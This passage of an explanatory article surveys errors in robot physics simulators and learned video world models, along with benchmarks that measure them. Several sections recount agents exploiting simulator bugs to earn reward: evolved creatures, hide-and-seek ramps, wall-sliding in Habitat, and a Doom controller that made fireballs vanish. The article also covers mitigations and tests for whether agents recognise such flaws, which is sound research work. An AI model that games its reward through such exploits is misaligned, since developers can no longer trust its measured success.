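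Many engines replace the round cone with a pyramid because flat sides make the calculation easier. ODE, Bullet and PhysX began in games and animation, where motion had to look plausible, according to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which presents a newer engine. In Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, four edges of a pyramid replace the cone at each contact point. This pyramid requires $|\lambda_x| + |\lambda_y| \le \mu\lambda_N$, so the one-kilogram block resists 4.9 newtons along the $x$ or $y$ axis but only 3.5 newtons along the diagonal. An earlier edition of the Genesis documentation describes the effect of direction as slight, which seems an understatement because the difference is 29% in the worst case. The pyramid also makes sliding blocks veer. In the ideal case, a block that starts sliding at 20 degrees to the $x$ axis meets friction only along that axis until its path has bent to 45 degrees.

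MuJoCo can use the round cone, but it relaxes the Signorini condition so that a computer can solve the equations quickly. As a result, a contact force can act on a sliding object before it touches anything. For this family of models, Abuelsamen gives the size of the gap as the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. At one metre per second, with $\mu = 0.5$ and steps of 2 milliseconds, the block would hover a millimetre above the table.

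### Contact made soft

MuJoCo also lets objects sink into each other a little. For a single contact, its documentation gives the resulting acceleration approximately as

$$a = d\,(-b\,v - k\,r) + (1-d)\,a_u$$

Here $a_u$ is the acceleration the object would have without the contact, $v$ is its speed, and $r$ is its position relative to the surface (negative inside it). The user sets the stiffness $k$ and the damping $b$. The number $d$, between 0 and 1, determines how firmly the contact holds.

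For a block resting on a table, $a$ and $v$ are zero and $a_u$ is gravity, so the block sits at a depth of $(1-d)g/(dk)$. With $d = 0.9$ and $k = 1{,}000$ per second squared, that is 1.1 millimetres. Because the formula doesn't include mass, a cork and a lead block with the same settings would sink equally far, although on a real cushion the lead would sink deeper.

Friction is soft in the same way, except that the term with $k$ disappears because sideways motion has no position to return to. A block that friction should hold on a slope therefore creeps downhill at a constant speed of $(1-d)g\sin\theta/(db)$, where $\theta$ is the slope's angle. At 20 degrees, with $d = 0.9$ and $b = 100$ per second, it moves 3.7 millimetres a second, whereas a real block would stay still for years. MuJoCo has an optional extra pass that suppresses the creep, but according to the documentation it can make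 scenes with many contacts unstable.

MuJoCo's developers argue that a contact model with adjustable softness may be more realistic than a hard one, because all real materials give way a little and designers often make the parts of a robot that touch things soft on purpose. Le Lidec and colleagues call this kind of softness a "numerical trick" for equations that would otherwise have no unique or stable solution. Both can be right, depending on how the stiffness is chosen. An engineer can measure a rubber fingertip and set the stiffness to match, but a stiffness chosen to keep the simulation stable doesn't describe any particular material. According to Abuelsamen, no paper among the 113 methods in the survey reports how deep a simulated fingertip sinks into an object it is gripping.

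The last source of error in a contact is the solver's stopping rule. When many things touch at once, the solver guesses the forces and improves the guess in rounds. MuJoCo's solver stops when the next improvement would be smaller than a set tolerance. According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), Bullet's may stop at a maximum number of rounds even if it hasn't found an answer. Solvers that adjust one contact at a time, a common type, have particular trouble when several fingers grasp a light object. In tests by Le Lidec and colleagues, these solvers produced jamming forces that had no physical cause and vanished once the object slipped.

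MuJoCo's solver can also start from the forces it computed on the previous time step. If it stops before converging, its result depends slightly on that starting point, so two states that look identical to the agent can lead to slightly different outcomes.

### Soft bodies, motors and delays

Engines have to include the shape of cloth and foam in the simulated state, so they divide these materials into small elements or particles and compute the forces between neighbours. Soft contact between rigid objects is a substitute that takes less computation, but it doesn't record how an object has been deformed. In an example from MuJoCo's documentation, someone presses a finger into soft material, pulls back faster than the material recovers, and presses again. The second push should feel different because the dent is still there, but MuJoCo simulates each contact as if the objects had already regained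 their shape.

Simulated motors tend to lack the lag and dead zones of real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues also point to the battery, whose voltage drops when the robot accelerates hard, reducing torque just when the robot needs it. The drop also depends on the battery's age and temperature. Hardly any simulator includes this effect. MuJoCo offers a simple model of lag, in which a motor's response $w$ approaches the command $u$ at the rate $(u-w)/t$ and covers 63% of the distance in time $t$, so whoever builds the scene partly decides whether a simulated robot has sluggish motors.

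A short delay can reverse the effect of a correction. Suppose a policy damps a robot arm's vibration by always pushing against the direction of motion, but on the real robot each command arrives 40 milliseconds late. The delay hardly matters for a slow sway of one cycle per second. For a vibration of 12.5 cycles per second, 40 milliseconds is half a cycle, so each push arrives when the arm is moving the other way and strengthens the vibration. In a simulator without delay, the same policy would have looked steady.

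### Engines compared

For GAUGE, Wang and colleagues tested three engines, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, against their motion-capture recordings. They measured the objects' friction, bounciness and stiffness, entered these values into the engines, and left every other setting at its default. No engine was accurate across all 14 kinds of experiment. The largest discrepancies were in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of solid foam. Tuning each engine to its task might narrow these discrepancies.

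One of the GAUGE experiments uses a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls that is hard for a physics engine to simulate correctly. The usual rule for impacts, which Le Lidec and colleagues describe, makes two surfaces separate at a fixed fraction of the speed at which they approached. Suppose three equal balls hang in a row, with the second and third touching, and the first hits the second at speed 1 and bounces without losing energy. If an engine applies the rule to both contacts at once, the second and third balls must leave together, because they were not approaching each other. Conservation of momentum then gives each of them a speed of 2/3, while the first ball rebounds at 1/3. In a real cradle, the first ball nearly stops and the last flies off with almost all the speed, because the shock passes through the row one ball at a time. The simulated collision still conserves both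 momentum and energy, so an agent could not detect the difference by checking for violations of those laws.

Physics engines can differ widely in how short a time step they need. As Abuelsamen recounts, Erez and colleagues (2015) closed a simulated hand around a capsule in four engines and looked for the longest time step at which each could still hold it. These time steps differed by a factor of 500, from milliseconds to tens of microseconds. MuJoCo tolerated the longest steps, but its own developers ran the test, and they used simplified shapes. Walking is less sensitive to the choice of simulation method. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot on flat ground, the contact model and solver hardly affected how well it kept its speed. Differences appeared only on rough, slippery terrain.

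The name of a simulator no longer identifies the physics engine inside it. Isaac Lab, a popular framework for training robots, can run on PhysX or on a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and the two engines make different errors when simulating contact. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) describes a way to distinguish these errors. Experimenters send both engines the same commands that a real robot received, then compare each result with what the real objects did. The simulated objects are not attached to the gripper, so they can slip.

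The effect of such errors on a finished policy is harder to measure. Abuelsamen found only one study with numbers linking simulator error to policy performance. In it, researchers fitted several simulators to a real robot hand with varying success. The policy from the best-fitting simulator grasped the object in 8 of 10 real attempts, and the policy from the worst-fitting one failed in all of its attempts.

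### Errors with the regularity of laws

Nearly all these errors are repeatable, which matters to an agent. MuJoCo has a well-defined internal state and computes the next one deterministically, so the same state and action produce the same error every time. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) uses this repeatability to study cases where a policy sets an object down correctly and the simulator then throws it out of place. The study replays an episode exactly, then runs it again with one setting changed. It traces many of the failures to a fixed threshold in PhysX that registers contacts where there are none.

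An inhabitant could study such errors as a physicist studies nature. In a world that runs on explicit Euler integration, a spring that oscillates once a second gains 48% in energy each second, while the energy of one that oscillates twice a second grows nearly fivefold in the same time. Measurements of many springs would fit a single formula in which energy grows at a rate of roughly $h\omega^2$. The inhabitant would find that $h$ is a constant of nature equal to 0.01 seconds, but would have no way to identify it as the length of a time step. The creeping block and the cork that sinks as deep as lead also obey simple formulas, and friction that is weaker along the diagonals would be evidence that space has preferred directions.

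These laws are good by the standard of internal consistency because they are short and universal. Errors from an unconverged solver are less regular and would look like noise to the agent.

Some agents can sense the engine's errors directly. Abuelsamen describes simulated touch sensors that measure how far two objects overlap. Most of the engine treats this overlap as an error to keep small, but the agent senses it as touch.

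### From twitching creatures to a fluttering fish

An agent can exploit an error in a physics engine without understanding it, whether it is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and strengthens whatever earns reward, or produced by evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects dozens of stories from researchers who bred programs and virtual creatures. In one, creatures selected for speed twitched their body parts, which made errors in the simulator accumulate and move them impossibly fast. In another, creatures pushed a limb into the floor between two time steps, and the engine threw them upwards when it corrected the overlap, adding energy that had no physical source. The creatures had learned nothing during their lives, but selection had kept the bodies and movements that scored well.

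In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a world built with MuJoCo. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls of the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents could propel themselves even when their feet were off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold on to it and move it along. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the hiders also found an exploit, pushing ramps into a corner of the play area at just the right angle to send them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

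Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy in the Habitat navigation simulator, and ran nine navigation policies in both. In Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot tends to stop. Policies had learned to use the sliding to take what Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, describe as shortcuts through space that a robot could not otherwise cross. With the settings of a 2019 competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was only 0.18. It rose to 0.844 after the researchers switched off the sliding and made other changes to the simulator. With nine policies neither figure is precise, but the change is large, and it means the competition had partly ranked policies by how well they exploited sliding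 along walls.

A policy can perform worse in reality than in simulation without having exploited the simulator. Chua and colleagues ran a navigation policy 66 times on a real four-legged robot, and it succeeded in 45.5% of trials, compared with a reported 53.9% in simulation. They attribute the difference to factors such as glass walls that the sensors missed and the depth camera's short range. The policy encountered situations missing from its simulator, which is a different problem from relying on something that only the simulator has.

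*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes an exploit by a policy for a robotic fish. The policy was trained with a model of water that needs little computation, because the force on a fin depends only on its motion at that moment. In this model, a large, slow stroke can be equivalent to a small, fast one. For example, a fin tip that swings 5 centimetres to each side once a second has the same top speed, about 31 centimetres per second, as one that swings 5 millimetres ten times a second. The two strokes have different effects in real water, where each stroke sheds eddies and sets the surrounding water moving, and both affect the strokes that follow. The researchers had fitted their model to moderate strokes, but without limits on its actions, the policy settled on a rapid flutter, which the real motor could not reproduce either.

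The researchers suggest that, in general, a policy will exploit whatever its simulator cannot distinguish, but they say their experiments don't prove it. They never let the unrestricted policy control the real fish. The mechanism is still plausible, and *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found the same thing with walking robots when the simulator was a learned world model.

Developers can remove an exploit by correcting the simulator, as with Habitat, or by forbidding the behaviour, as with limits on the fish's strokes. They can also reduce the reward for it. NVIDIA's published code for training robots on assembly tasks measures how far parts overlap and cuts the reward as the overlap approaches a millimetre, so the robot no longer benefits from forcing a peg through the side of a hole. All three methods require someone to have noticed the error, or at least guessed where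 it would be. In hide-and-seek, the agents kept finding new bugs after the developers had fixed an earlier one.

### Using an error without recognising it

The hiders discovered that a ramp pushed into a corner at a certain angle disappears. We cannot tell from the exploit alone whether they also represented this as a flaw in the simulation, something that happens in their world but would not happen in a real room.

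If real ramps did slip through corners, MuJoCo's handling of corners would have been accurate, and the developers would have had no bug to report. Training would still have used the same observations, rewards and random numbers, and it would have produced a network with identical weights. The network cannot depend on how real ramps behave, because no information about real ramps ever reached it. The hiders' knowledge of the corner is therefore knowledge of the simulator, as is their knowledge that boxes are solid.

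This argument covers only agents whose whole experience comes from one simulator. An agent with outside knowledge, such as a policy first trained on recordings of real robots, could recognize that it is exploiting a flaw in the simulator, but the exploit alone doesn't show that it does. We can tell that video game speedrunners use glitches knowingly because they talk about glitches and expect the next version to remove them. We couldn't infer this from their fast times alone.

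An agent could notice that the corner is odd without any outside knowledge, since every other wall in the game stops a ramp. But an isolated exception, like the ceiling glitch in the platform game, may be just another law of the game. To represent the exception as unreal, the agent needs some idea of another setting in which it would not occur, and has to connect that setting to the game.

Evidence that an agent distinguishes a simulator's error from an ordinary law would have to show the agent treating the two differently. The most direct test is to move the agent to the real setting without further training and watch its first attempts. An agent that regards wall-sliding as a peculiarity of the simulator should avoid walls before any collision teaches it to. The Habitat results give no sign of this, since policies that had benefited from sliding lost their advantage on the real robot. The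 policies may not have represented the difference, or may have represented it without it ever influencing their actions.

A positive result would need a control, because an agent might stop sliding along walls merely because real camera images are unfamiliar. The experimenters could test it with photographic images and walls it can still slide along, and with plain graphics and walls that stop it. They should also check whether the new images disrupt unrelated skills, such as turning left. If they do, the agent is confused, and the experimenters cannot conclude that it has recognised anything.

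If an agent makes predictions, experimenters could ask it what a ramp will do in a corner of the game and in a corner of a real room. Different answers, given before the agent has tried the real corner, would be good evidence that it distinguishes the game's physics from real physics. If the agent only outputs actions, experimenters could probe its activations. Detecting the ramp trick there is not enough, because the probe may only be detecting a corner. Stronger evidence would be a signal that is common to several unrelated errors in the physics engine and absent from ordinary physics. Changing that signal should also make the agent stop exploiting all of those errors while it still walks and pushes boxes normally. Some robot policies do carry information in their activations about which world they are in, but that falls short of marking particular regularities as unreal.

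Developers can also use two unrelated errors to test whether an agent groups them together as faults of the simulator. Suppose an agent uses both the sliding walls and the vanishing ramps, and the developers repair only the walls. An agent that had grouped the errors together might then check whether the ramps still vanish, while one that had learned them as separate laws would have no reason to. The agent might also check because any change in its world makes it cautious, so the developers should compare its response to a change in an ordinary law, such as the weight of the boxes. An easier first experiment would be to run the robotic fish's unrestricted policy in real water and see whether the fish flutters.

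## Worlds generated by models trained on data

The world generated by a learned world model has whatever physics the model learned from its training recordings. Developers can't trace an error in that physics to a line of code and correct it, as they can with a physics engine.

### From recordings to a world

The raw material is video. If an agent is going to act in the world, the model also needs a record of what the player or robot was doing at each moment. During training, the model receives a stretch of past frames and an action, and has to produce what came next. It learns a probability distribution

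$$p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{t-m},\dots,o_t,\;a_t)$$

over the next observation $o_{t+1}$, given the frames still in its memory and the latest action $a_t$.

*Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to December 2025, distinguishes two designs. The first compresses observations into a compact state and predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The network learns what the numbers in this state represent, so none of them has to be a mass or a position. The second, the video model, predicts new frames from earlier ones and keeps no explicit state.

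Most current video models make frames by denoising, also known as diffusion. In training, a program mixes a real frame $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

$\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_k = 0.25$, the picture is at 50% strength and the noise is at 87%. The network is trained to estimate the noise in the mixture by reducing the squared error, $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2$. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the past frames and the action, until a picture remains. This takes a lot of computation for full-size frames, so most systems compress them first.

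The model then adds the new frame to the history, which it uses to predict the next frame. Because each frame starts from fresh noise, the same history and action can lead to different results. This randomness is appropriate for a coin toss, but not for a ball rolling off a table, which should land in the same place every time.

### What the training leaves out

The training error is a sum over the picture, and nothing in this procedure totals the momentum, energy or number of objects in the room. A 1,280 by 720 frame has 921,600 pixels, and a distant ball might cover 100 of them. If the ball vanishes, a model that works directly on pixels gets about 0.01% of the picture wrong.

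A model may still learn that balls persist, since this helps it predict video, and researchers have looked inside video models for such knowledge. But even a model that imitated its recordings perfectly would copy their peculiarities. If someone films a falling ball at 120 frames a second and plays it back at 30, the fall takes four times as long and the apparent acceleration drops by a factor of 16, to 0.61 metres per second squared. A model trained on unlabelled footage has to infer whether the clip it is continuing is in slow motion. Mixing the two speeds in one scene would make the generated world inconsistent, even though a world entirely in slow motion would be consistent.

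Generated worlds can also lose track of objects that are out of view. A physics engine stores a cup behind the agent's back as a set of numbers and keeps updating them, whereas a pure video model has only the frames that showed the cup. Suppose a model's memory covers 60 seconds, and an agent looks at a burning candle, turns away for 90 seconds and turns back. No remaining frame contains the candle, so the model has to generate that part of the scene without any record of it. Even with a longer memory, the model would have to infer how far the candle had burned down. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, described an extreme case in Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft from the companies Decart and Etched. When a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model replaced the surroundings with a new world.

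Errors also build up because the model feeds on its own output. Suppose every frame adds an error of size $\varepsilon$, and the model multiplies the error it receives by a factor $r$. After $n$ frames the total is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{r^n-1}{r-1}$$

One minute at 24 frames a second is 1,440 frames. If $r$ is exactly 1, the error reaches $1{,}440\,\varepsilon$, and if $r$ is 1.002, it reaches about $8{,}400\,\varepsilon$. If the model pulls each frame slightly back towards normal, with $r = 0.99$, the error never exceeds $100\,\varepsilon$. Long-run stability therefore depends heavily on how a model handles frames that are already slightly wrong, but ordinary training doesn't prepare it for them because it uses real past frames. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) reduced the drift in a generated version of the game Doom by adding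 noise to the past frames during training. A model that pulls strange frames back towards normal may also turn an unusual cup into an ordinary one.

### Interactive worlds in late 2026

Genie 3, part of Google DeepMind's Genie series, turns a text prompt into a world that a user can move through at 24 frames a second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). It builds each frame from the earlier frames and the user's last action, without an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene (TechTalks, *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications*, 2025).

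Its successor, Genie 4, appeared as a research preview on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, it adds sound and speech, lets users change the weather or add people by typing while the world runs, and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. This implies one minute for Genie 3, although DeepMind had claimed "a few minutes" in 2025. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reported that Genie 3 used up to a minute of past detail for each frame, so the one-minute figure may describe the length of its memory rather than how long its worlds stayed consistent.

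Genie 4 adds a language model to its video model. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) says that the language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the scene, breaks a task into steps and checks whether each one has happened. In principle, it could keep a fact like "the candle is lit" in text after the image of the candle is gone, but it would not calculate how hard two objects collide. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that details still drift over time and that objects abruptly change or vanish.

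Genie 4 has several competitors. The video company Runway released its second interactive model, GWM Worlds 2, some months earlier, and The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* also mentions Alibaba's Happy Oyster. DeepMind claims better collisions and aerodynamics for Genie 4, but the benchmarks described below came out too early to test it. The nearest evidence is one benchmark's test of a version of Gemini Omni, the model on which DeepMind says it based Genie 4's appearance and behaviour.

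### Forty experiments for eight generators

Physicists test a theory by measuring something, and several benchmarks now do the same to generated video. The broadest is by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*. It has 40 tasks, from pendulums and collisions to mirrors, melting ice, magnets and soap films. Each begins with a picture of the set-up and a text prompt saying what happens next. Eight generators produced four videos per task, 1,280 in all. Programs then tracked the objects and checked a relation that needs no ruler or clock. For instance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed $v$ rises to a height $H = v^2/4g$ and lands at a distance $R = v^2/g$, so

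$$\frac{H}{R} = \frac14$$

whatever the speed, the strength of gravity or the size of a pixel.

Visual consistency, judged by a vision-language model, makes up 15% of a video's score, and physics makes up 85%. The physics part counts only if the consistency score is at least 80 out of 100. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 out of 100, ahead of MiniMax H3 with 54.89 and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super with 42.46. CogVideoX 1.5 came last with 18.81. The scoring gives partial credit, so these numbers are not percentages of laws obeyed. In one pendulum test, for example, a relative error of 20% earns half marks.

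The free-fall videos all passed the consistency check but did poorly on physics. Their average score was 26.61 out of 100, and 12 to 15 of those points came from visual consistency alone. Rescaled to 100, the physics portion of the score was only about 14 to 17.

Two tasks with ice show how a model could score well without simulating the physics. When plain ice melts in a glass of water, the level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight. Seedance scored 95.61 on this task and no other model scored above 15. If a stone is frozen into the floating ice, the level should fall when the ice melts. A 10-gram stone with a volume of 4 cubic centimetres displaces 10 cubic centimetres of water while the ice carries it, but only 4 once it sinks. All eight models, including Seedance, scored zero for physics on this task. A model that always kept the water still would pass the first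 task and fail the second. Keeping the water still might also explain why every model did well on the task in which water stands at equal heights in connected vessels. Gao and colleagues suggest that such stable arrangements may be easier.

The measurements seem reliable on clean videos. The physics score averaged 97.53 on 480 animations built to follow the laws. On generated videos, the programs ranked pairs in the same order as a human rater 52% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 57% of the time. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the score of any one clip. A low score on a hard task may mean that the required event never happened. Only 57% of the videos for the hardest tasks passed the consistency check.

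*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) used people instead of trackers to judge 2,000 videos from eight generators on a scale from 1 to 5. It recruited 459 raters and kept the answers of 352 after quality checks. The raters scored 13 physical laws separately from persistence, meaning whether objects kept their shape and continued to exist. Wan 2.2 and Veo 3.1 tied for the best overall score, 3.28. Averaged over the generators, scores were lowest for solid objects (2.79) and highest for light and shadow (3.24).

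A single grade would hide differences between persistence and other aspects of physics. LTX-2 scored only 2.48 for persistence but 3.04 for fluid behaviour, while the smaller Cosmos model scored 2.77 for both. An agent in a world like LTX-2's might do better to watch for objects that change than for liquids that move unrealistically. However, human raters are unlikely to notice that gravity is 10% too weak, even though they can see that a glass has vanished.

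### Inconsistent worlds and worlds that are only wrong

A low score in any of these tests could mean that the generated world has no stable rules, or that it has stable rules that differ from nature's. Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing two objects within one video, comparing the measured gravity with Earth's, and repeating the same experiment.

| A generated world in which... | Objects in one video agree | Gravity matches Earth's | Repeated runs agree |
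|---|---|---|---|
| gravity is weak everywhere | yes | no | yes |
| heavy things fall faster, by a fixed rule | no | only for some objects | yes |
| each video has its own gravity | yes | rarely | no |
| each object has a random gravity of its own | no | rarely | no |

The worlds in the top two rows are consistent but wrong, and the one in the bottom row is inconsistent. Whether the world in which each video has its own gravity is consistent depends on how many sessions the observer sees. An agent that lives through one session would find a single steady gravity, while a developer who trains a robot in a thousand sessions would find that gravity changes from one session to the next.

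*Principia*, the benchmark from September 2026 that compares paired objects, applies the first check. Thozhiyoor and colleagues calculate for each object a quantity $F$ that ought to be the same for both, and score the pair as

$$S = 1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}$$

The score is 0.67 if two blocks should reach the bottom of their ramps together but one takes twice as long. Gemini Omni averaged 0.85 on these ramps, the best of the six generators, but only 0.30 on balls dropped from different heights. Larger models did not always score higher. The 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 2.5 beat the 2-billion-parameter version on ramps and pendulums but did worse on bouncing balls.

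All six models did badly when one object had to push another. A ball released from higher up a ramp should knock a block farther, and the score is the share of scenes in which the distances were in the right order. No model scored above 0.074. Guessing would score about 0.5, so many of the videos probably failed before the distances could be compared, for example because the block didn't move at all.

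The formula takes the absolute difference between the two blocks, so the score is the same whichever arrives first. A generator in which the heavier block always arrived first by the same margin could therefore get the same average score as one in which the order varied at random. Keeping the sign of the difference between the tracked positions should distinguish the two cases.

In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supply the other two checks by measuring physical constants. They put a checkerboard of known size in the scene, track an object and fit its acceleration. The method works: on their own recordings of dropped objects, it gave 9.78 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.38. They then had generators continue simulated scenes in which gravity was exactly 9.81.

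| Model | Dropped objects (m/s²) | Thrown objects (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 1, frame by frame | 10.83 ± 2.93 | 7.41 ± 1.15 |
| Cosmos 2, 2 billion parameters | 4.29 ± 5.06 | 13.23 ± 4.31 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 10.49 ± 3.93 | 12.54 ± 3.30 |
| Hunyuan Video | 0.94 ± 0.72 | 0.68 ± 0.57 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5.84 ± 2.55 | 4.60 ± 3.67 |

Thrown objects in Cosmos 1 come closest to following a consistent but incorrect law of gravity. Their gravity is about a quarter too weak and varies fairly little between clips. But dropped objects in the same model fall faster than on Earth, so no single value of gravity fits both. Cosmos 2 is less consistent, with thrown objects accelerating three times as fast as dropped ones and enormous variation within each group. The very low values for Hunyuan Video are harder to interpret because it starts from one still picture, which gives no clue to the playback speed, while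 the Cosmos models see a short piece of video first.

Mistakes about materials are a better example of consistent error. Upadhyay and colleagues dropped a steel ball into honey, corn syrup and glycerine, and slid a block down ramps with different surfaces. Generators tended to make unusual materials behave like ordinary ones, so honey wasn't thick enough and plastic wasn't slippery enough. The generators' results varied no more for these materials than for the others. This is what one would expect if a model replaced a rare law with the average of common ones. An agent could not discover the mistake by repeating the experiment.

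### Whether other models notice

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, could find violations. Generated clips would have made this too easy, because they often contain visual flaws that give them away. So the team used the simulator Isaac Sim to render clean scenes in which they deliberately broke one relation, and mixed these with correct ones. Each model classified a video as pass or fail.

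Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four models, was right in 66 or 67% of cases (the paper gives both figures). Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Qwen models scored between 50 and 55%, where guessing would give about 50%. Gemini 3 Flash got 90% on weights hanging from springs, which a viewer can judge from how far the springs have stretched, without timing anything. It got 47% on rolling cylinders, where a hollow cylinder should arrive a particular amount of time after a solid one. A model that treated a tie as correct would reject accurate videos and accept inaccurate ones.

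The prompts specified which phenomenon to check. An agent that sees a strange motion during another task has no such hint, so these figures probably overstate what it would notice unprompted. On the other hand, the models could only watch and couldn't repeat the experiment, and newer Gemini models may be better observers.

False alarms are as easy to find as missed violations. In one video that Lin and colleagues collected, a teapot turns in front of a mirror. People rated its reflection 4.7 out of 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it 1, with the explanation that the reflected spout pointed the wrong way. In scenes with fluids, Gemini's average rating was 1.86, against 3.57 from people. Its average rose to 3.29 when the prompt listed specific things to look for, and because its ratings depend so much on the prompt's wording, they are weak evidence about the world in the video.

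### Policies that exploit a learned world

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, showed early on that an agent can exploit errors in a learned model. They trained a network to predict a simplified version of a scene from Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions. The controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever shooting. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way.

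In the least random version of the predicted world, the controller survived for 2,086 time steps on average, close to the limit of 2,100. In the actual game it lasted 193, slightly less than a player making random moves. The researchers then made the predictions more random, so that the controller could not rely on any trick. At a suitable setting, it survived for 918 steps in the predicted world and 1,092 in the game. Too much randomness made the task too hard to learn.

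Training finds such errors because it selects the plans with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good in reality, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will look about 2.5 better than it is. A larger search increases this overestimate and also leads the agent towards actions that nobody took in the recordings, where the model has the least data.

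Later methods try to make the agent wary of those regions. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained several models on the same data and used the uncertainty in their predictions to lower the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent should be. This helps when the uncertainty is high where the models' predictions are wrong. It doesn't help with an error that all the models share, such as honey that is too thin because they were all trained on the same videos. The recent work on legged robots in a learned simulator found that exploitation still occurs.

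Models trained without images can also produce inconsistent worlds. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but the map reconstructed from their routes contained streets that don't exist, some running over others at impossible angles. Networks that had learned good routes without the right map often couldn't find their way back after a forced detour.

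In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, it did not recover Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best described its answers were odd and changed with the sample of solar systems. Again, a model had predicted the next step well without learning one law for the whole world. Checking relations between objects, as the video benchmarks do, can reveal failures that next-step accuracy does not show.

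### Robots in generated worlds

Mei and colleagues point out that physics engines need carefully built objects and handle cloth and other soft materials poorly, which is a reason to use video models with robots. A video model can learn about cloth from footage of it, and can also generate examples of failure, which help a policy learn to recover. They list violations of physics and poor instruction-following in long videos as obstacles.

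Developers are already trying out generated worlds as simulators for robots and cars. The Free Press Journal describes an experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them before any real attempt. In February 2026, the self-driving car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 as the basis for a driving simulator.

Driving is a hard case because the events that matter most are rare. In *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) test generated collisions for conservation of momentum and for gains in kinetic energy. Suppose a car at 10 metres per second hits a parked car of equal mass, and in the generated video the parked car leaves at 10 metres per second while the other continues behind it at 5. Total momentum has grown by 50% and kinetic energy by 25%. Real crashes only lose kinetic energy, to heat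 and bent metal, so the test penalises gains but not losses. The tester has to assume the masses, because generated cars have none. Chen and colleagues found that videos of high visual quality frequently contained severe violations, which matters if a driving policy is meant to learn from them how hard a crash will be.

Whether such failures invalidate a robot test depends on what the test is for. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, 2025) ran eight versions of a robot policy inside an adapted Veo video model and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The simulator predicted well which versions would do better, even with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds. This is good evidence that it can rank policies, though one company made the policies, the video model and the comparison. A simulator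 that makes every policy look 20 points worse can still rank them correctly, but the ranking fails when an error favours one policy over another, as sliding along walls did in Habitat.

A finished policy is unlikely to exploit a simulator's errors during testing, since it didn't learn there. Training inside the generated world is riskier, but it can work if the search is limited. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran a policy in a learned world model, kept the imagined runs that succeeded, and trained the policy to imitate them. Its success rate rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. Because the policy copied selected examples instead of searching freely for reward, it had less room to discover ways to exploit the model's errors.

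Their world model stayed coherent for a little over 20 seconds, long enough to pick up an object and put it somewhere. Genie 4 stays coherent for two minutes, which would cover a longer chore. Neither is long enough for a robot that tidies a kitchen, because a cup it puts in the cupboard in the first minute must still be there in the tenth.

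## When two worlds can be told apart in principle

An agent can detect a simulation's departure from reality only if the departure changes the probabilities of the agent's observations. If we know exactly how two worlds behave and which policy the agent follows, we can calculate how distinguishable the worlds are, measured by how often the best possible test correctly identifies which one the agent is in.

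### The best possible test

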